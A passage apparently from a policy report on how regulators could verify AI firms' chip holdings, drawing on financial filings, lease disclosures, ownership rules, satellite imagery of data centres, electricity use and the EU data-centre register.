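| Leases them, and the lease has begun | A right-of-use asset and a lease debt |
| Leases them, but the lease has not begun | A note on future leases |
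| Commits to a minimum amount of cloud service | Running costs, with future payments in a note |
| Rents by the hour | Running costs only |

Chips can also belong to a separate financing company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by Apollo and Blackstone, for a company whose only purpose is to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The reported aim was to keep the deal off Anthropic's balance sheet. Under US accounting rules, Anthropic would generally still have to record the lease once it began, but the chips and the loans would be in the other company's books. A regulator who looked only at the equipment Anthropic owns would miss these chips.

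### What firms have to publish

Some of the largest AI developers became public companies in 2026. SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic, listed its shares in June. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private but may list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

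A private company's obligations depend on where it registers:

| | Accounts | Owners | Loans secured on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Generally none in public | Generally not public | Public notices in state registers |
| United Kingdom | Public, but shorter for small companies | Public for anyone with more than 25% or other significant control | Public register |
| Singapore | Public unless the company is exempt | Shareholders public; controllers visible only to authorities | Public register |

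In Delaware, where many American technology firms register, a corporation files a short annual report that lists its directors but leaves out its shareholders and accounts. A limited liability company files no annual report. A private firm that sells shares to investors usually sends the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, a brief notice with the amount raised and the names of its executives.

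Singapore exempts solvent private companies from filing accounts if they have at most 20 shareholders, none of them corporate. A subsidiary of a Chinese technology company would not qualify, because its parent is a corporate shareholder, but its accounts would cover only the subsidiary. They might show that it had paid a billion dollars for "computing services" without revealing who used them.

A lender that takes accelerators as security files a notice in a public register of secured loans so that other lenders know about its claim. Reporters found Megaspeed's pledge to Alibaba's subsidiary in company records of this kind. The notice may describe the equipment precisely or refer only to "all assets", but either way a regulator can learn from it the name of the lender, who probably has a list of the equipment.

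### What an auditor checks

An auditor usually starts with the fixed-asset register, which lists the firm's equipment with dates, costs and often locations. To test whether the equipment exists, the auditor picks some entries, compares them with invoices and bank payments, and may inspect some of the machines in person. For leased chips, the auditor can ask the owner to confirm the contract.

Auditors also look for assets that a firm has left out. They may pick a machine in the data hall and trace it back to the asset register, or check payments made after the year-end for bills that belong to the previous year. They tend to worry more about overstated assets, because investors lose money when equipment turns out not to exist. Audits are therefore more useful to a regulator for detecting that recorded chips are missing than for finding undeclared ones.

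Auditors also tolerate errors too small to mislead investors. A common rule of thumb is around 1 per cent of total assets, though auditors adjust it to the company. For a firm with $20 billion of assets, that is $200 million, or 5,000 chips at $40,000 each. An auditor could therefore miss or disregard several thousand chips in the wrong place and still approve the accounts.

A firm that hides chips from a regulator has little reason to hide them from its auditor, and may want lenders to count them. If it shows its bank a register of 82,000 new chips but declares only 70,000 to the regulator, the two documents contradict each other. The regulator could pay the auditor to compare them line by line. The auditor would do this separately from the annual audit and report a list of differences instead of an opinion on the accounts.

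### From dollars to chips

The figures of 70,000 and 82,000 come from the earlier stock balance, in which a firm's declared purchases fell short of its suppliers' deliveries. Suppose the regulator has only the firm's accounts, which show $2.8 billion of spending on accelerators and the equipment around them. The basic calculation is:

number of chips = spending ÷ price per installed chip

An installed chip, including its share of the server and network, might cost between $30,000 and $45,000, so the firm could have bought between about 62,000 and 93,000 chips. The firm's own figure implies an average price of $40,000 and the suppliers' figure implies about $34,100, both of which are plausible. The accounts are precise enough to expose a false declaration of 40,000 chips, which would imply a price of $70,000 each, but not to resolve the 12,000-chip difference between the firm's figure and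 the suppliers' figure.

Invoices could show which of the two totals is right. The totals imply prices of $320,000 and $273,000 for a server with eight accelerators. If the firm bought one type of server at a steady price, the regulator might need only a few invoices, but if it bought several types, the regulator would first have to separate the spending by type.

The dates of the payments matter too. If $300 million of the $2.8 billion was a deposit for next year's chips, the other $2.5 billion bought between 56,000 and 83,000 chips. The suppliers' figure would then be barely possible, because it would require an average price of about $30,500. The firm may also have included a new building in the total, which would lower the estimate further. A regulator should ask what the total includes before using it to estimate the number of chips.

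For rented chips, the equivalent calculation divides the rent by the hourly price and the number of hours. The estimate can be far off if the price is a guess. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 GPUs, or at most about $7.80 per GPU per hour. Someone who knew only the monthly payment and guessed $5 an hour would have estimated 342,000 GPUs, as much as 55 per cent too many.

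Rental prices also depend on the length of the contract. Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments. The company said in its filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A firm's computing bill can therefore rise much faster than the number of chips it uses.

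### Nvidia's revenue in Singapore

A supplier's accounts can help a regulator estimate how many chips are in a country, but only if the regulator knows what the geographical figures measure. In the fiscal year ending January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue, $23.7 billion, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore. Shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 per cent of revenue. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, quotes Nvidia's explanation that customers centralised invoicing in Singapore and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

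Voronoi (2025) puts Nvidia's total revenue that year at $130 billion, so shipments to Singapore came to less than about $2.6 billion. Using the billing figure to estimate the hardware in Singapore would have overstated the amount at least ninefold. Nvidia disclosed both the billing and shipment percentages, but its accounts do not show where the other $21 billion or more of products billed to Singapore went.

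The same problem affects the other countries in Nvidia's breakdown. By billing address, the United States accounted for 47 per cent of revenue and Taiwan for 16 per cent. Many server manufacturers are Taiwanese, so some of the chips billed to Taiwan are probably in American data centres.

Nvidia has since switched to sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. It warns in *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. Caro reports that customers headquartered in the United States account for more than two-thirds of Nvidia's revenue under this method.

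The new method is somewhat better for checking American firms, because a compute declaration covers a firm's chips wherever they are. It is worse for finding chips in a particular country, since a machine that an American company installs in Malaysia now counts as American. In either case, the "customer" may be a server maker, and Nvidia's accounts do not identify who buys the servers. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10 per cent of its revenue, but it need not name that customer.

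Nvidia's accounts are also a poor source for the number of chips. Its revenue includes sales of network equipment and gaming graphics cards as well as accelerators, and the price of an accelerator depends on the model and the buyer. A regulator would need unit sales by model and customer. Nvidia has those figures but does not have to publish them.

### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is a rare chance to see how much a large AI developer's accounts reveal about its hardware. An amendment on 2 November put the company's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Nearly all of these commitments are for computing power and infrastructure.

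Much of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed will go on electricity, buildings and services over the next two decades, so dividing the total by the price of a chip would not give a sensible estimate of its holdings. At $30,000 to $45,000 each, the full sum would buy between 20 and 30 million accelerators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about half is due by 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Only $69.8 billion was due within 12 months of 30 September.

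The total includes arrangements worth $213.8 billion that carry a right to terminate or conditions that must be met before they begin, so not all of it is a firm commitment. Anthropic also leaves out contracts with no fixed dollar amount, under which it estimates that it may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion.

Journalists calculated quite different totals from the October version. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range starting at $542 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven infrastructure contracts and got $630 billion, and Parekh's figure was about $800 billion. These totals could all be correct. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, points out that the filing's measures overlap and cannot simply be added. The same lease can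 appear in a table of contracts and again in a table of future payments, much as one chip can appear in two firms' declarations.

#### What the filing reveals about hardware

Anthropic owns very little of the compute it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Even if it had spent all of that on accelerators, it could have bought only 11,000 to 16,000, compared with more than 220,000 GPUs in the SpaceX deal alone. By 30 June, Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

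The prospectus lists Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD as the kinds of chip Anthropic uses. It also describes a plan, Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the buildings and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips directly. Forlini reports that rent under five-year leases will total $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Leasing should make Anthropic's future accounts more informative, because leased chips appear on the balance sheet and many cloud services do not.

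The contracts attached to the prospectus contain some of the most useful details, but Anthropic has blacked out many of the numbers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists prices per pod (a block of linked chips) and the capacity units behind Amazon's funding among the omissions. SEC rules let a company withhold such details if it treats them as private and they are not material to investors. A regulator who knew the price per pod and the number of chips in each could estimate the total number of chips fairly well from the rent.

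Rijo also describes an Anthropic subsidiary that leases equipment from Broadcom and can cover the rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The interest, normally 9 per cent a year, is added to the debt. The firm could therefore receive many chips while paying almost no cash for them for some time. A regulator who followed only bank transfers would be misled, and would have to look at the firm's debts as well.

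The running costs are a better guide to present use than the commitments. Anthropic's computing bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which would pay for about 320,000 accelerators running continuously at $8 per chip-hour, or about 855,000 at $3. That range is too wide to check a declaration, especially because Anthropic uses four families of chips with different prices, and the bill doesn't show where the chips are.

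#### The same deals in other companies' filings

Outsiders could learn about some of these deals before Anthropic published any accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces them through the filings of Anthropic's suppliers. SpaceX's prospectus includes the $1.25 billion-a-month agreement, which covers two clusters until May 2029. Either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. A July filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company, records a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028.

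Suppliers' accounts are a good place to look for undeclared compute, because the firm under examination does not write them, but searching them is laborious. Cape Fear Advisors had to use four other companies' filings to estimate the debts of the company that bought Google's chips for Anthropic at about $35 billion. It also found that a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings. A large supplier may not consider one contract important enough to file separately, and a private supplier files nothing.

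### How a buyer hides its parent

All these methods depend on knowing which companies belong to the firm. If the firm rents 5,000 chips through a company that nobody connects with it, the rent will not appear in its declaration and may not appear in its consolidated accounts.

The simplest way to hide ownership is to use a nominee, who holds shares in their own name on somebody else's behalf. The register correctly names the legal owner, but a private agreement gives the benefits to another person. A buyer can also divide its stake among several people. Where the law requires owners to report only holdings above 25 per cent, five relatives with 20 per cent each can all avoid disclosure, unless the authorities ask whether they act together. A third method is to add a company from a country with a secret register to the ownership chain, so that an investigator learns the company's name but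 cannot find out who owns it.

A lender or large customer can also control a company without owning any of it, so a regulator needs to ask about loans and large customers as well as shares. Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba's subsidiary raised the possibility of this kind of control.

#### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress tried to expose American shell companies with the Corporate Transparency Act, which it passed in January 2021. From 2024, the law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control. The information went into a confidential database for law enforcement and certain other users. The Treasury originally expected about 32 million companies to report.

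In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. The requirement now applies only to foreign companies that register to do business in an American state, and they do not have to report owners who are US persons. The exemption covers the kind of company that appears in the smuggling prosecutions, such as the Florida estate agency with no property deals.

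Supporters of the exemption reasonably objected to the burden on millions of ordinary small businesses. A chip regulator could avoid most of that burden by requiring only companies that buy or rent more than a certain number of accelerators to name their owners. It would need such a rule for large firms anyway, because even the original law exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees, more than $5 million in American sales and an office in the country.

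#### BIS's ownership tests

BIS has used two tests to stop a restricted company from buying through a subsidiary. One, the ultimate-parent test for advanced chips, covers Chinese-owned buyers in places such as Singapore.

Some exporters apparently doubted that this test still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington on 29 May 2026. Two days later, BIS confirmed that the test still applied, while officials argued privately about whether their policy had created a gap. Exporters who sold to Chinese-owned subsidiaries without a licence may now face penalties for sales going back to 2023.

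The other test, known as the affiliates rule, concerns ownership by companies on the Entity List. Until September 2025, a subsidiary of a listed company was not restricted unless BIS had listed it by name, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying. The affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS adds their shares. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a buyer and another owns 25 per cent, the rule covers the buyer because the total is 55 per cent. If they owned 25 and 20 per cent, the rule would not cover the buyer automatically, but the exporter would have to treat the connection as a warning sign.

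The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. It was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless the government extended the suspension, so an exporter cannot tell from the 2025 text alone whether the rule applies today.

While it applied, the rule made exporters responsible for tracing owners. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not establish the size of its stake had to apply for a licence. Tracing owners is demanding for a small distributor, but less so for a company selling servers at several hundred thousand dollars each. Neither test would help with sales inside the United States, such as those to Aivres, the Californian server maker with a listed Chinese parent.

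### The licence for New Matrix

A government can also have the right to ask about ownership but fail to use it well. After BIS began reviewing H200 licences case by case in January 2026, the Commerce Department approved sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company that was to build the chips into AI computers.

Reporters for The New York Times went to New Matrix's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish version of their report (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), describes an empty grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company, which was 17 months old, and the reporters found little evidence that it existed in China.

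The company's owners were a bigger problem than its office. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Times used Chinese company records to link the owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that the Commerce Department had blacklisted in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive semiconductor companies. The second approved buyer referred to in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* had similar problems.

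Many companies register at one address and work at another, so an empty registered office does not prove that a company is a front. New Matrix may also have given BIS information that the reporters did not have. Approval does not mean that any chips arrived, and Mills notes that Beijing has held back large-scale H200 imports. Still, if officials had visited the office and searched company records before granting the licence, they would have had the same questions as the reporters, early enough to demand answers.

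A broader ownership rule would not have changed much here. New Matrix was in China and needed a licence anyway, so officials could already have refused one. They needed to investigate the applicant better. Avellar recommends that exporters use specialised software to search company filings for links to restricted parties, which would catch some cases before an application reached BIS. She sees this as a check before the sale, not a way to monitor the buyer afterwards, because an owner can sell its shares the week after delivery.

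### Confidential filings and Form PF

Firms would reasonably refuse to publish much of what a regulator needs, such as the price of a pod or the address of a cluster. American financial regulation has a precedent for collecting this kind of information in confidence. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to gather data on hedge funds and other private funds, which do not publish accounts, and the SEC created Form PF to do so in 2011.

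Under the original rules, advisers managing at least $150 million in private funds had to file the form. Most filed annually, but the largest hedge-fund advisers filed quarterly and gave more detail about their borrowing, investments and trading partners. The public cannot see individual filings. The SEC shares the data with other financial regulators, uses it to choose which advisers to examine, and publishes industry-wide statistics.

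A chip regulator could copy this structure fairly closely. Small users would file a short annual form or nothing, and firms with large clusters would report their chips, sites, leases and owners each quarter. But like Form PF, the system would depend on firms to report accurately, so the regulator would still have to check the forms against other evidence.

When a company's filings are public, people whom the regulator does not have to pay can check them. Journalists, investors and rivals, some with money at stake, compared Anthropic's prospectus with other companies' filings within days. Nobody outside the government can check a confidential form this way, so a false entry may survive for years if the agency lacks the staff to find it. The unrated visits in BIS's tracking system suggest that this is a real risk.

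Anthropic's listing combined confidential review with public disclosure. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, almost five months before the public version appeared. SEC staff can also ask for the unredacted text of contracts that a company has redacted in public filings. A chip regulator could similarly receive full contracts and serial numbers while the firm published a few totals, such as the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it owns and the chips it rents.

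Publishing only industry totals, as the SEC does for private funds, would be harder for AI compute. Thousands of funds contribute to the SEC's statistics, but a handful of companies have most of the large AI clusters. If a total covered only two firms, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

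## Finding undeclared compute and reconciling the totals

A firm can keep chips out of its accounts by buying them through a company that nobody connects with it, and the regulator may never learn which suppliers to ask. But the chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. The equipment at a large site is visible in satellite images, and the officials who approve the site and the companies that supply it keep their own records. These sources are much less exact than an invoice, but they can lead a regulator to an undeclared building.

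### How to find a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds sites for its public database of large AI data centres. Its analysts look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on a roof. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the analysts need images with about 30 centimetres per pixel, which they buy from commercial satellite companies.

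The search often starts with a vague report. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts scanned images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. There they found buildings that could be data centres and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident while looking for a Meta one in an Ohio business park.

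Local permits can provide details that the images lack. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Forty generators of 3 megawatts (MW) each would suggest a site of up to 120 MW. The application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. However, Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand, and that builders change their plans.

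Electricity companies have better figures because they meter their customers. They also hear about large projects early, since their engineers have to check whether the grid can supply them. A regulator could ask every electricity company for a list of customers that draw more than 10 MW, then cross off the steelworks, hospitals and declared data centres. The remaining list should be short enough to investigate. A site that generates all its own power would not be on it, but gas turbines need air-quality permits, so the regulator could look for such sites in the permit records.

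Equipment makers can also help reveal undeclared compute. A new site needs transformers, chillers and generators, which buyers often order long before the chips arrive. Network equipment is more closely tied to the number of chips. In a common H100 design, each chip has its own 400-gigabit network port, so a firm that bought 112,000 ports and declared 100,000 chips would need to explain the difference. The count is rough because firms buy spare parts and some use other designs. It is also not a fully independent check, because Nvidia sells much of the network equipment as well as the chips.

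None of this proves that a building is in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a site has started operating, because a hall full of busy accelerators gives off much more heat than a finished but empty one.

### Estimating a site's power from its cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment a building can support. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

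IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. The formula divides by a cooling overhead because the cooling units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

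Other estimates are less precise. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six sources on the total power of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 150 MW, the true figure is probably between 107 and 210 MW.

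Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method does not work at all for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious external fans.

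### Public estimates of the world's accelerators

Epoch AI's database lists 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a firm has no other sites just because the database lists none. The gaps are mostly smaller sites, foreign ones and those that opened before 2024, which Epoch AI generally leaves out.

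The database also shows that power is an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, and computing capacity equivalent to 818,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW but about 36 per cent more computing capacity, equivalent to 1.11 million H100s, probably because the two sites use different chips.

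A separate dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, is based on sales instead of buildings. Epoch AI estimates total chip sales from manufacturers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as its error range. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

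One of Epoch AI's adjustments shows how uncertain such figures can be. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data explains that if this share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, which seemed wrong for a company expanding its AI work so quickly. The group therefore raised the share to about 13 per cent. The correction was sensible, but it increased the estimate of Meta's purchases by nearly a fifth.

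The ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China and group many smaller buyers into a large "Other" category. They also count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so they show little of the computing capacity available to Anthropic or OpenAI, which rent most of theirs. In September 2026, Epoch AI launched a third dataset, which estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

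These datasets are most useful to a regulator as a warning system. If a firm declares 100,000 chips and outsiders estimate 300,000, the regulator should find out why. The datasets also weaken the objection that a confidential government register would reveal where the largest clusters are, because anyone can already look up many of their locations.

### The EU's register of data centres

The European Union has tried to make operators report their data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to file a report every year. At 1.4 kilowatts per installed accelerator, that threshold equals about 360 chips. The 50-megawatt threshold in the American bill on environmental reporting equals around 28,600 chips.

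Operators must report each site's owner, municipality, opening date, floor area, installed IT power and energy use separately, so a firm cannot combine several sites into one national total. The duty is part of an energy efficiency law and does not require a count of accelerators. But installed IT power is nearly enough for a regulator to estimate that count, provided it knows how much of the equipment is for AI.

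The first round of reporting was patchy. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted reports from 770 data centres, 35 per cent of an estimated 2,199:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
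| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35 per cent is not a true compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 sites includes an unknown number that are too small to have to report. Of the 770 sites that reported, only 608 were above the 500-kilowatt threshold. If half of the 2,199 were above it, the compliance rate would be about 55 per cent. The estimate may also miss some sites, because it relies partly on a commercial directory in which listing is voluntary.

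More recent Dutch figures allow a fairer comparison because both counts cover sites of at least 500 kilowatts. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch agency that collects the data lists 104 data centres, while the industry association counts 186, so about 56 per cent appear to have reported. Many of the reports were also incomplete. Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre research and certification company, found that 27 per cent of the Dutch sites in an earlier round did not report their energy use, and that these sites had 48 per cent of the floor space.

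The gaps had several causes. No EU country could say how many data centres it had. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Landlords of shared data centres often lack data on their customers' servers. Operators also had little to fear if they failed to report. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* identified no consequences for doing so. The second round did not solve these problems, and confidentiality concerns compromised it, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

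Under the regulation, the Commission and national governments can see the reports for individual sites but must keep them confidential. The public gets only national and EU totals. Lighthouse Reports' journalistic investigation *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes a legal challenge seeking disclosure. The Commission already has the site-level data, so secrecy is less of an obstacle for an AI regulator inside it, though lawyers would have to decide whether that regulator may use energy reports to enforce the AI Act.

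On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed sustainability labels for individual data centres above the same threshold. It expects the first in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Under the Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the database would automatically generate a label for every site that reported. This would give operators who want a good label a reason to report and make a missing label easier to notice. The label would still not show how many accelerators a site contains.

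### From megawatts to chips

Once a regulator knows a site's peak power, it can estimate the number of chips:

chips = site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per installed chip)

The overhead factor is the site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information. The power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and the network. An H100 server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

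The hypothetical firm from the stock balance declared 100,000 chips, while its suppliers' deliveries implied 112,000. Suppose that the electricity accounts of the firm and its known subsidiaries show a combined peak of 190 MW for its data centres. With an overhead factor of 1.25, the estimate is:

190,000 kW ÷ (1.25 × 1.4 kW) ≈ 109,000 chips

A 15 per cent error in the power per chip widens this to between about 94,000 and 128,000. The overhead factor is also uncertain, and if it is anywhere from 1.2 to 1.4, the full range is about 84,000 to 133,000.

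The type of chip can matter even more. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip once the other equipment is included. The same 190 MW would support only 80,000 of these chips, although they would have much more computing power than 109,000 H100s. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly which chips a site has before estimating their number from its electricity use.

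A yearly electricity bill is a poorer starting point than a peak reading, because data centres do not always run at full capacity. Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. If the regulator knew only that the firm had used 1.2 million megawatt-hours in a year, an average of 137 MW, the peak could be from 171 to 228 MW. That range is equivalent to about 98,000 to 130,000 chips, even if the other two figures were exactly right.

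### Reconciling the four figures

The firm's accounts showed $2.8 billion of spending on accelerators, enough for between 62,000 and 93,000 chips. The firm started the year with 40,000 chips and resold or retired 10,000, so the accounts imply that it ended the year with between 92,000 and 123,000. The regulator now has four figures for the same stock:

| Source | Chips | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
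| Firm's declaration | 100,000 | Whether it is honest and complete |
| Suppliers' deliveries | 112,000 | Timing, duplicates and unreported resales |
| Accounts | 92,000–123,000 | Price per installed chip |
| Peak electricity | 94,000–128,000 | Power per installed chip |

The accounts and the electricity are consistent with both the declaration and the deliveries. The middle estimate of 109,000 is not good evidence for the suppliers' figure, because each chip would use 1.52 kilowatts if the firm has 100,000 chips and 1.36 if it has 112,000, and both are plausible for an H100. The regulator would have to know the power per chip to within a few per cent to tell which count is right.

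Averaging the four figures would also be a mistake. Averaging helps when the figures differ only because of random measurement errors. Here, one party may be lying, and a false figure would pull the average away from the true one.

A large hidden site can push the estimate well above the declared total. Suppose satellite analysts find a 60 MW data centre that the firm uses through a company unknown to the regulator. It could hold about 34,000 H100s. Adding it to the 190 MW raises the estimate to 143,000, with a range of 124,000 to 168,000 for the same 15 per cent error. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 100,000 chips that the firm declared, so the regulator can tell that something is wrong without a precise count. It must still confirm that the firm is the user and that the halls are not half empty.

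The 12,000-chip gap is small in comparison, but 12,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 24 days.

To resolve the gap, the regulator needs serial numbers so it can ask the firm about each unmatched chip on the suppliers' delivery lists. The electricity figure can still help check the firm's answers. If the firm says that 12,000 of its H100s are running in a particular hall, that hall should draw about 21 MW.

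### When agreement between sources counts

Two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they would not both be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two estimates each have a typical error of 15 per cent. If the errors are independent, an overestimate in one will often offset an underestimate in the other, and the typical error of their average is 15 ÷ √2, or about 10.6 per cent. In general it is:

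typical error of the average = e × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Here e is the error of each estimate, and r is the correlation between the errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. When r is 0.8, the average has an error of 14.2 per cent, only slightly smaller than that of a single estimate.

If three methods of finding hidden sites each miss 30 per cent of them for unrelated reasons, only 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of the sites will be missed by all three. If the methods all miss the same sites, using them together will still miss 30 per cent.

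Seemingly independent sources can share errors. Epoch AI's two main datasets, one based on buildings and the other on sales, partly depend on each other. The group uses its sales-based ownership data to infer which chips are in many of the buildings, and it uses its building data to estimate how many chips xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns. If the two datasets agree about xAI, that is therefore only weak confirmation of either. The group discloses these links and also warns that the errors in its ownership estimates for different companies may be correlated.

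Its test of the cooling model has a similar limitation. The model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values, but the analysts had adjusted the model using some of the same values. A fairer test would use sites that were not used in the adjustment. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a second satellite-based model to private clients, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A regulator could buy access, but both models would probably miss a building with no visible cooling.

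The hypothetical firm's declaration and accounts may come from the same asset register and so repeat the same omissions. The suppliers' delivery records and the electricity readings are more independent, because different companies recorded them for different purposes. They are less independent if the regulator uses the suppliers' description of the chips to choose the power per chip, because a server maker that recorded the wrong model would then distort both figures.

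Deliberate concealment is harder to guard against than ordinary error. If the firm uses one secret company to order the chips, pay for them and sign the electricity contract, the chips will be missing from the firm's order, payment and electricity records. Satellite images are useful here because they show the building whatever name is on the contract, but someone still has to trace the company to the firm.

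### Layers of verification

Two papers apply these ideas to agreements between governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, which it calls largely independent. The first is security features inside the chips. Two more use devices outside the chips, with network taps intercepting the data that chips exchange and sensors measuring quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

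The six layers are meant to have different weaknesses. If a firm extracts the secret keys from its chips and fakes their reports, a power meter will still register the electricity the chips use. If the firm tampers with the meter, the technicians who helped may reveal it. The paper describes satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to these layers.

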